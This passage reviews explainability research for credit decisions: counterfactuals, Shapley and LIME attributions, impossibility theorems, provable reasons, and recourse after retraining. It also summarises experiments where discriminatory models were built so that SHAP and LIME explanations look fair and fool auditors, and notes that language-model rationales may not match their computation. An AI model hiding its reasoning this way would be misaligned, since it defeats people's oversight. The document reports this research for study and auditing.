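| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | What is the smallest change in her data that would have led to approval? | An income of 3,250 euros, if 1,000 euros, one year and one loan count equally |
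| DiCE | What are several different changes that would have led to approval? | For example, an income of 3,250 euros, six years in the job, or no loans and 2,750 euros |
| Contrastive explanation method | What is missing from her data that keeps the result a refusal? | Income and years in the job |
| Ustun and colleagues' integer programme | What is the easiest permitted change, if there is one? | None, if she can earn at most 2,500 euros and can't wait |
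| Karimi and colleagues' interventions, extended to job changes | What could she do, counting the side effects? | Get a raise to 3,250 euros or a new job at 3,500 euros |
| LIME, fitted to the score | How does the score respond to small changes near her case? | 20 points per 1,000 euros, 5 per year and −10 per loan |
| Shapley values against people who just passed | How much of the gap between her and them does each input account for? | Income −10, years in the job −15, loans 0 |

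## Mathematical results on what explanations can guarantee

Anyone who can run a lender's model can check a counterfactual explanation. If the model approves the applicant when her income is changed to 3,250 euros, that income would have been enough for that model, however complicated it is. Most people want to conclude more. If an explanation assigns a negative number to income, an applicant may infer that a small raise would help. She may also assume that 3,300 euros would have been enough because 3,250 was. Several theorems establish when such conclusions are safe.

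### What an attribution reveals about changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the person.

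The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model's output responds to a small change in one input. It assumes that some of the reference cases lie outside the small range she is asking about, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range, as neural networks of moderate size are. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution is reliably better than guessing. If a rule has at least a 90 percent chance of recognising each model whose output rises with income, there are models whose output falls with income that it has at most a 10 percent chance of recognising.

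An example with one input shows why. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the applicant earns 2,000 euros and the reference applicant earns 2,500. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 2,000 minus the score at 2,500. One possible model awards 20 points per thousand euros, so the scores are 40 and 50 and the attribution is −10. Another model gives the same two scores, and so the same attribution, but its score falls from 42 to 38 between 1,900 and 2,100 euros before climbing to 50. A raise of 100 euros adds two points under the first model and subtracts two under the second, and the applicant can't tell from the attribution which model the lender uses. The full proof extends this to any two local behaviours by adjusting the models outside the local range until their attributions match.

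In some model families too small for the theorem to cover, an attribution can still have the opposite sign from the model's slope. One example is the family of models ax² − x, with a person at x = 1 and a reference group whose values average 0 and whose squared values average 0.6. The attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, that happens about 30 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for their version of this example between 25 and 50 percent.

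They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For a model with ten inputs whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms, whether a 5 percent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 percent. A lender can easily run the model that often, but an applicant who has only a letter can't.

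### Recourse and stability

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) studied two other properties, recourse and robustness. An explanation provides recourse if, whenever a change within the person's reach would give her a good enough result, it points towards such a change. Robustness, a strict form of stability, means that a tiny change in her data never makes the explanation jump. They proved that for any reasonable measure of a good enough result, there is a model for which no explanation method has both properties. This can happen even when the model itself has no jumps. The theorem needs only mild assumptions, chiefly that people can sometimes improve their result and that the range of possible data extends beyond what any one person can reach.

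A hypothetical lender approves loans of up to 5,000 euros, and secured loans of at least 15,000, but refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most 6,000 euros. Someone who asked for 8,000 can succeed only by asking for less, and someone who asked for 12,000 only by asking for more. Between 9,000 and 11,000, either would work. The explanation can be written as a number, negative for "ask for less" and positive for "ask for more". If this number changes continuously with the amount requested, it must be zero somewhere between 9,000 and 11,000. An applicant who asked for that amount gets no direction, even though either one would lead to approval.

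A nearest counterfactual avoids the zero, but its advice can change abruptly. The advice to someone who asked for 9,990 euros is to ask for 4,990 less, while the advice to someone who asked for 10,010 is to ask for 4,990 more. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when it conflicts with robustness, and suggest giving people the whole set of directions that would work. They also prove that if every weighted average of two approved cases would be approved too, the nearest counterfactual is unique and has both properties. The proof uses straight-line distance and assumes that a person can change any input.

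*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) also proves that no method can satisfy certain combinations of desirable properties. It derives five distinct types of counterfactual from the combinations that are possible.

Explanations can also change because the lender retrains its model. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and two equally accurate models rank them in opposite orders. If the lender replaces one model with the other, an explanation that ranks the two inputs must either reverse their order or misdescribe one of the models. The lender can avoid this only by leaving the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a theorem with a four-line, computer-checked proof. When a lender has to list principal reasons in order, the order of closely correlated inputs may therefore depend on which model training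 happened to produce. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions, and that giving one number to the whole group can help.

### What an explanation adds to the decision

An explanation can be accurate and still tell the applicant nothing new, as when a lender explains a score of 35 by stating that the score was 35.

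*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines when an explanation tells its recipient something new. A loan applicant can narrow down the models she considers possible using what she knows about the lender and the result she got. The explanation is informative if discarding the remaining models that don't fit it can rule out some pattern of results on a random sample of other cases. Faithfulness compares an explanation with the model behind the decision, whereas informativeness also depends on what the recipient already knows. The same explanation can therefore be informative to an auditor who knows what type of model the lender uses and uninformative to the applicant.

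They then prove, for several common methods, which background knowledge is enough. They assume numerical data in which any combination of values can occur.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's slope at the person's data) | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and can't change quickly |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
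| Anchor (a rule under which the result usually stays the same) | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual without proof that it is the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score can't change quickly and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
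| Counterfactual proved to be the nearest | None of these | No further knowledge needed |

The negative results depend on how flexible rich families of models are. A deep decision tree can draw a tiny box around any single case and treat it differently from the cases around it. Even if the lender approves the applicant's data with an income of 3,250 euros, such a tree could refuse the same data with an income of 3,300. But if the applicant knows that the lender uses a single cut-off on income, a refusal at 2,000 and an approval at 3,250 guarantee approval at 3,300 and every higher income.

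A limit on how fast the score can change helps in a similar way. Suppose the invented lender tells its applicant that an income of 3,500 euros would have scored 65, and that a 100-euro change in income never moves the score by more than two points. She can work out that any income from 3,250 to 3,750 euros would have been enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching such information to counterfactuals, because applicants tend to assume that a little more income or savings can't hurt.

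Günther and colleagues show that if one explanation of a given type is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, though for anchors they prove this only when the rules don't overlap. Their standard is demanding, because explanations count as informative only if they let the recipient exclude a pattern with certainty. A recipient who relies on what lenders' models are usually like could learn more, but the researchers leave that case to future work. Even under the strict standard, a checked counterfactual can show whether a mistake in the applicant's data mattered.

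### Whether the decision was wrong

An explanation can reveal how a model behaves without revealing a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge decisions by the lender's own standards. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the model put the probability of repayment for people with her data below the lender's threshold when it is actually above.

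If a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant, and the two should get the same decision, then one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If it shows that a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment near her case when it should raise it, and its simple model fits closely enough, then some estimate nearby is wrong, but the error may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for anchors. All three results assume that the applicant's intuitions are correct, so in practice she could often conclude even less.

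They argue that disagreement among models should also persuade a lender to reverse a decision. If 30 out of 100 models from the same training process would have approved the applicant, a model picked at random has an estimated chance of at least 30 percent of being wrong about her. Only one answer is correct, so either the 30 models or the other 70 are wrong. The argument assumes that her data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise notes that a model's uncertainty about a case is not really an explanation but can help someone argue for a reversal.

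The applicant has a more direct argument if the lender used wrong data. If she can prove that her real income is 3,250 euros, and the model approves her at that figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to run a limited number of "what if" queries. They also want lenders to consider evidence that the model never used, just as a professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at the student's drafts.

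### Reasons that come with a proof

Researchers in formal explanation use logic and optimisation software to prove statements about a model instead of estimating them from samples. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of inputs that, once fixed, guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other inputs take (*Beyond Explaining Predictions*, 2026).

In practice the other inputs often vary only within a limited range. The invented lender gave its applicant 35 points and needed 60. Suppose income can be at most 3,000 euros, time in the job can be at most three years, and the loan can be removed. These changes would add at most 20, 10 and 10 points respectively. With income fixed at 2,000 euros, the best possible score is 55. Her income is therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal, and no correction to her loan record or employment dates within these ranges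 would have changed the result.

Job tenure and the loan together are another sufficient reason, because with both fixed the best score is again 55. Neither can be dropped, so this reason is minimal in a weaker sense, but it is not the smallest one. A program that starts with all three inputs and tries to remove them one by one ends with this pair if it removes income first. To find the smallest reason, it should first try to remove the inputs that can move the score least.

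The computation needed to explain a decision depends heavily on the type of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that a smallest sufficient reason can be found quickly for a weighted sum with a threshold. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. It is harder still for neural networks, where even checking a proposed reason can be intractable.

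*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining models that add up the outputs of small neural networks, each of which takes only one input. The method first uses a verifier, software that proves statements about neural networks, to rank the inputs by how far each can push the result towards the threshold. It then finds the smallest sufficient reason. The number of checks this requires on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas trying every combination takes exponentially many.

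On one credit dataset, the smallest reasons contained 3.8 inputs on average and took 133 seconds to compute. On home-equity loan applications, they contained 5.6 inputs and took 318 seconds. Replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to between five and seven seconds. But when the researchers checked the resulting reasons with the verifier, only 31 percent on the first dataset and 25 percent on the second were sufficient.

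Other researchers have made provable reasons practical for less restricted models. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) allows inputs to interact. For suitable patterns of interaction, it reduces the number of checks from exponential to linear, although finding the smallest reason remains hard. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains a simplified network built so that any reason sufficient for the simplified network is also sufficient for the original. *FAME* (2026) handles an image-recognition network for which exact methods are impractical.

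Optimisation software can also prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one. Ustun and colleagues did this for weighted sums, and Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) note in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that it is possible for any model made of linear pieces, including many neural networks. Solving these problems can also take exponentially long in the worst case. Günther and colleagues showed that such a proof makes a counterfactual informative even when the model could be very complex, because the applicant learns that every smaller change would also have led to a refusal.

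### Recourse after the model changes

An applicant may need a year to follow a lender's advice, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a mortgage applicant who makes the suggested changes and is refused again. Their method certifies that a counterfactual will still lead to the desired decision under every model whose parameters stay within fixed distances of their current values.

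For the invented lender, suppose each of the three weights may move by up to one point while the threshold stays at 60. In the worst case, the weights become 19 for income, 4 for years in the job and −11 for loans. With an income of 3,250 euros, the applicant would then score only 54.75. The applicant needs about 3,530 euros to reach 60 under every permitted set of weights. The certificate covers infinitely many models, but the lender only has to check the worst one. For a weighted sum, simple arithmetic is enough to find that model. For a neural network, finding it takes an optimisation program that works with a range for every parameter.

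No guarantee can cover every possible model change, since the lender could switch to a model that refuses everyone. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) therefore requires only that a counterfactual remain valid with a chosen probability across a defined set of models. Limits on parameters may not be the best way to define that set. According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), a network's parameters can change a lot while its predictions barely change.

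Ordinary retraining can also change a model more than a certificate covers. In tests reported in *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), small, bounded changes to the parameters altered 0.95 percent of predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9 percent. Counterfactuals from Jiang and colleagues' method mostly remained valid after retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

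A lender can also build recourse into the model from the start. *CERBO* (2026) trains boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, so that a requested share of people can get a better result within a fixed limit on changes. The method could guarantee a share of 70 percent in 11 of 12 test settings, compared with two for an earlier method, and typically lowered accuracy by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The guarantee is statistical, with an allowed failure rate of 10 percent, and it covers the group as a whole, so an individual applicant may still have no way to be approved.

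### Open questions for small credit models

Many credit models are far simpler than the ones in the negative theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models such as the invented lender's, but even a linear model's attributions can be misread. The applicant's number for income was −10 because she earned 500 euros less than the reference applicant. If she knows both figures, she can divide the first by the second to recover the weight of 20 points per thousand euros. Her number for loans was zero because she and the reference applicant had one loan each, so she can't recover the weight for loans. If a scorecard awards points in bands, an attribution that compares someone who has three recent card inquiries with someone who has none doesn't show how many points two inquiries would have earned.

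Whether an applicant knows that a model is simple matters as much as whether it is. If a lender uses a shallow decision tree but the applicant doesn't know this, she can't rule out a deep one, so her explanation may still be uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. If the lender publishes its whole formula, an attribution adds nothing she couldn't calculate herself. The theorem doesn't establish how much a partial disclosure, such as "we use twelve criteria and no combinations of them", would help her in practice.

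Fokkema and colleagues' positive result covers a weighted sum whose inputs can take any value. It doesn't apply if the lender approves anyone with either a high income or a long time in the job, because an applicant whose values fall between those of two approved applicants may have neither. It can also fail to apply when an input must be a whole number, such as the number of loans. The theorem also doesn't show how many real applicants are close enough to a jump to be affected.

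Formal proofs take little computing time for small models, so computing time is a poor reason to skip them. The lender still has to choose the range of values each input can take. If the applicant's time in the job could be up to four years instead of three, her income alone would no longer be a sufficient reason, because the best possible score would rise to 60. A certificate for recourse likewise depends on which changes to the model or threshold the lender expects. An income of 3,530 euros would still be enough after small shifts in the weights, but not if the lender raised its threshold to 70.

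Freiesleben and colleagues' results apply to models of any size. With the invented lender's formula, the applicant can confirm that her figures add up to 35, but she would need the lender's repayment records to find out whether people with her figures usually repay.

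## Computer tests of faithfulness and stability

An impossibility theorem shows that a method fails for some model, but not how often it fails for models like those lenders use. To find out, researchers train models on credit data or similar records and generate explanations for hundreds or thousands of people. They check whether the explanations match the models' behaviour, and whether rerunning the software or retraining the model changes a person's explanation.

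### Testing without an answer key

For a complicated model, there is no list of the true reasons for a refusal, so testers change the applicant's data and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. There are several ways to do this, and they can give conflicting results.

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or unpaid debts, and an applicant with both receives an explanation that mentions only the bankruptcy. The explanation passes a test of sufficiency, because the model still refuses her when a tester keeps the bankruptcy and clears everything else. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the model also refuses her when the tester removes only the bankruptcy. A third measure checks how well the numbers in an attribution predict changes in the model's output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves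 that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

### Different methods, different reasons

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same predictions. The data included German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, which covers 4,937 criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. The study measured how far the methods agreed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked and the direction of their effects.

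For a neural network trained on COMPAS, ten of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, compared with seven in COMPAS. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model based on a weighted sum.

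Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Two methods that estimate the model's slope agreed closely, as did two that estimate how much each input contributed to the output, while the two pairs disagreed with each other. But a lender that has to name four principal reasons still needs to pick one list. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and researchers. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

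*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with developers setting how much disagreement to allow. This would make the choice of method less important, but it would not show that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### The same method run twice

A lender that uses only one method may still get different reasons each time it runs the software. SHAP must fill in values for the features it treats as missing, and most programs take them from a random sample of past cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and the same person with new samples of 100 cases, a size the official tutorials often use.

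In one example from the German Credit dataset, a neural network confidently predicted a bad outcome for an applicant. Two runs of the explanation method used the same model and the same data about her. The first listed credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors, while the second listed savings, checking account and credit history.

The researchers found that explanations could change when SHAP was rerun or the model was retrained, in tests on four datasets and several types of model. Rerunning SHAP generally changed the explanations more than retraining did on the larger datasets, while retraining usually mattered more on the smaller ones. They also found that a common measure of stability, the overall distance between two sets of numbers, can make explanations look stable even when the top factors change, which people who read only those factors would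 notice.

Larger samples help but take longer. With 100 past cases, explaining the decisions for the 9,000 people in one test set took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Replacing the random sample with a few typical cases found by a clustering program made the explanations more repeatable, but they could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. A lender could also fix the random seed, the number that determines which cases the program draws. It would then get the same reasons every time, though another seed might have produced different ones.

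The type of model also affects how stable explanations are. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) calculated a stability index for LIME explanations on German Credit, where higher values mean greater stability. The index was 0.791 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.636 for LightGBM, which adds up many small trees.

### Commercial tools for refusal notices

These experiments used general-purpose software and small public datasets. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes a more realistic test by FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford University. The researchers trained credit card default models on records from one of the three national credit bureaus, then selected 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would have refused. Five technology companies took part in a task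 to name four drivers of each refusal, and the researchers also tested four open-source tools.

The study used two tests. In the neighbour test, the researchers looked for applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named factors. If the model approved many of these neighbours, something other than the four factors must have mattered. In the perturbation test, the researchers improved the four factors where possible and counted how many refused applicants the model then approved.

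The table gives averages for the four tools that used SHAP to pick the factors raising the predicted risk most, the three LIME tools, and four factors chosen at random. The two complex models, a neural network and XGBoost (which works much like LightGBM), each used 652 inputs, while the logistic regression used 44.

| | SHAP | LIME | Random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours approved, complex models (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
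| Refusals that became approvals, complex models (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Neighbours approved, logistic regression (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refusals that became approvals, logistic regression (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did well in the neighbour test and LIME did little better than chance. On logistic regression, a different method did better in each of the two tests, so a lender's choice of test could decide which tool looks more faithful.

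Two other SHAP tools ranked factors only by the size of their effect on the predicted risk, whether they raised or lowered it. A lender using such a tool can give an applicant a reason for refusal that actually counted in her favour. With the worse of the two, the complex models approved 24 percent of the neighbours. A lender could easily overlook the small setting that made the difference.

Even the better tools often selected different factors. On the complex models, two of the four better SHAP tools shared on average only 1.8 of their four factors for the same applicant. The overlap rose to 3.1 when Blattner and colleagues grouped factors by type of loan, the broadest grouping, but only to about 2.3 when they grouped them by kind of information, such as credit limit or severe delinquency. They write that most of the disagreement disappears once one groups related factors or allows for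 correlations between them, but their figures support this only for the grouping by type of loan, and a reason as broad as "mortgage" would tell an applicant very little.

The companies also had to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. For logistic regression, the tools proposed eight changes on average, which were enough for 80 percent of applicants. For XGBoost, they proposed 62, which were enough for only 36 percent. One tool reached 98 percent, but with 235 changes per applicant. Some applicants were far from the threshold, which made the task harder. The test did not account for how one change might affect other inputs.

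For about a third of the applicants, the reasons a tool gave for the refusal shared no factors with the changes it proposed. A notice that correctly states the principal reasons may therefore not show applicants how to get approved.

### What a fixed reference solves

A lender that wants to avoid random sampling can keep the reference applicant fixed and compute Shapley values exactly, as in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. It will then get the same result every time, but it may still have chosen an inappropriate reference. The calculation also mixes the applicant's data with the reference applicant's, without checking whether anyone could plausibly have the resulting combinations.

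*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a similar procedure that a US bank proposed for refusal notices. The bank's illustration uses a reference applicant with favourable values, at the 75th percentile of each input. The paper argues for a reference applicant closer to the approval threshold, which the bank's procedure allows, because the notice has to explain why the applicant failed to qualify, not why she falls short of a very strong applicant.

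Even with a better reference, Shapley values would still split a joint penalty between two factors, which can keep both off a notice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent inquiries 2.5. The first two factors get 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

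Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also incomplete. If the lender adds the 4 points when either factor is bad, correcting only one of two bad factors changes nothing, so the ranking would leave out both.

### Equally accurate models

A lender can often train several models that predict equally well but rely on different inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier results on this problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed in 2020 that a counterfactual found with one model may not work with an equally good alternative. Brunet and colleagues showed in 2022 that models with nearly identical accuracy can give the same input opposite signs, and that there is no way to predict when this will happen.

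In the FinRegLab study, an XGBoost model and a large neural network were similarly accurate. But when the better SHAP tools explained both models' predictions for the same people, only 30 percent of the factors matched. The two models may rely on different information, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP. Either way, the reasons in a refusal notice could depend heavily on which model the lender chose.

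*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models trained on credit card data from Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest predictors of default kept similar SHAP ranks across models, while the ranks of other factors varied widely. The paper suggests that a factor with a high but unstable rank may be a poor basis for a refusal notice. This is sensible advice for learning what generally predicts default, but a notice under Regulation B has to give the reasons behind the lender's actual decision, even if another model would have produced different ones.

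### Recourse after retraining

Retraining can cause the same problem for someone who follows a lender's advice. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal and colleagues updated models with data from a later period, from another place or with errors corrected, and found that each kind of update could invalidate the advice of leading methods. They also proved a trade-off between keeping the required changes small and keeping the advice valid after an update. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), by Upadhyay and colleagues, introduced ROAR, the first method designed to produce advice that stays valid after such updates. Black and colleagues studied whether a counterfactual for one neural network also works on another in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021).

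A change of threshold can have the same effect. The invented lender told its applicant that an income of 3,250 euros would have been enough. Suppose her employer raises her pay to that amount a few months later, but by then the lender has increased its threshold from 60 to 65. Her score is 65 + 5 − 10 = 60, so the lender refuses her again. She now needs an income of 3,500 euros, or she can wait until she has completed her second year in the job, which brings her score to 65.

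A recommendation of 3,500 euros from the start would have protected her against the higher threshold, but it would have required a 20 percent larger raise. A margin also helps people who narrowly miss the target. With 3,200 euros she would have scored 59 and failed even under the old threshold. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats robustness to such imperfect execution as a separate property.

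Researchers have since developed many methods that add some kind of margin, but tested each one against model changes of their own choosing. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran the same tests on eight methods. One of their four datasets, HELOC, contains applications for home-equity loans. They trained five neural networks on it, generated counterfactuals for 250 refused applicants per network, and checked these against 200 changed versions of each network. The changes included retraining on resampled data, starting training from a different random point and using a different architecture.

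The table shows the share of requests that produced a counterfactual which worked on the original model and, on average, still worked on the changed models. The distance is the average change per input, measured in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Still works | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52% | 0.44 |
| RBR | 65% | 0.49 |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 83% | 0.86 |
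| ROAR | 86% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | 94% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 99% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 |

The search by Wachter and colleagues stops just past the threshold, so it isn't surprising that about half of its counterfactuals failed when the model changed. RobX avoided nearly all failures but required more than twice as much change. APΔS required the least change of all and looks like the best compromise on these data, but on a breast cancer dataset only 53 percent of its counterfactuals met the same standard. When the researchers retrained those networks from a different random starting point, just 11 percent still worked. A lender would have to test the methods on its own model and on the kinds of update it expects to make.

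The most reliable methods also have practical drawbacks. According to *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, RobX needs careful tuning and a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate, while BetaRCE has to run every candidate counterfactual through a set of models.

The benchmark doesn't test whether the methods propose changing things people cannot change, such as their age, or how long the other changes would take. Every changed model also kept the same 50 percent cut-off, so the results don't show how well the methods would protect someone whose lender becomes stricter.

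### Explanations that hide discrimination

The failures described so far are accidental, but a lender may also want to make a discriminatory model look fair. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models for which SHAP and LIME consistently produced explanations that appeared fair. They used data on income and reoffending, and the models lost very little accuracy through the deception. The experiments show that such deception is possible but don't show that any lender has practised it.

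A lender may not need to build a deceptive model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough for a provider to find one that neither the person nor an examiner can contest. A lender can search for such an explanation by varying the method, reference and random sample, or by choosing among the many valid counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that none of the proposed ways to detect manipulated explanations can rule out manipulation in general.

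Auditors can catch some manipulated explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment to test whether measures of explanation quality could tell manipulated explanations from correct ones. A measure called AXE always gave the correct explanations a better score, while another, PGI, failed at least one of the tests. Inspecting the model is safer, because the 2026 review reports a proof that auditors who rely on post-hoc explanations can still be deceived in this way, even when everyone can see the model's predictions.

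### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

People don't need a post-hoc explanation for a model they can read, but developers often assume that such models predict less well. Researchers usually compare models by AUC, which in lending is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

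In the FinRegLab study, logistic regression scored 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871. Interpretability probably accounts for only part of this gap, because XGBoost also had almost 15 times as many inputs. One company designed a model with 20 inputs to be easier to interpret. The study doesn't match results to companies, but the lowest score among the six company models was 0.844, so the interpretable model scored at most 0.027 below XGBoost.

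Results for logistic regression vary widely elsewhere. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven datasets, using a different accuracy score that also has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression scored 0.015 below XGBoost on one dataset and 0.616 below it on another. An interpretable neural network beat XGBoost or scored within 0.02 of it on six of the seven.

Explainable boosting machines have done especially well. These models learn a separate curve for each input, sometimes with a few pairs of inputs, and add up the results, so anyone can see how much each value contributed to the total. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9188 for them across 40 datasets, versus 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM led by about 0.001. In health screening, *Target leakage, not model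 class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that an explainable boosting machine matched nearly every alternative to within 0.005. The explainable boosting machine also scored about 88,000 people in 0.1 seconds, while one of the newer models took more than 19 minutes.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly keep the model's structure sparse take significantly longer to train.

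For data in tables, a lender usually gives up little accuracy by choosing a good interpretable model. It also no longer needs LIME or random samples to find out how the model treated an applicant. But it still has to choose a reference applicant to decide which reasons are the main ones, and an equally accurate model might have produced different reasons. Advice can also go out of date, as it did for the invented lender's applicant, even though that lender's formula had only three terms.

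### What the test data leave out

Most of these results come from a few public datasets that are much smaller than a large lender's records. German Credit has 1,000 applicants, and the HELOC data in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark have 8,291 cases and 20 inputs. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on datasets with more inputs, so tests on datasets with few inputs may understate disagreement for a lender that uses hundreds.

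Public datasets also don't include a lender's approval threshold, its rules outside the model or the notices it sends. They don't show how often the lender retrains its model or what changes when it does, so researchers have to simulate the updates. Real updates may invalidate less advice than the benchmarks suggest if the lender makes only small, careful changes, or more if it replaces its whole system.

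The FinRegLab study used real credit bureau records, but its models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that lenders do. About 45 percent of the training cases had no repayment outcome, mainly because those applicants never got the card. The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so the study could not test how lenders turn a model's inputs into the wording of a notice. A lender may have to condense hundreds of inputs into four standard phrases, and an accurate list of factors can become vague or misleading at that stage.

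## Tests of step-by-step rationales written by language models

A lender can also give the whole application to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The reply may read like a loan officer's memo: the applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has been in her job for only a year and already has a loan, so the bank should refuse. The lender needs no separate explanation software.

A language model learns from huge amounts of human text, in which people often give reasons for decisions, so it can supply the reasons that usually accompany a refusal. But a calculation inside the network made a refusal likelier than an approval, and the stated reasons need not describe that calculation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), found that whether models explained their own decisions accurately depended on the model, the task and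 the type of explanation, and concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general.

A model's written reasons can influence its decision only if it writes them first, because it then computes the decision partly from that text. Even then, the reasons may be unfaithful, since something in the application may have made a refusal likely before the model wrote them.

### Changing one detail

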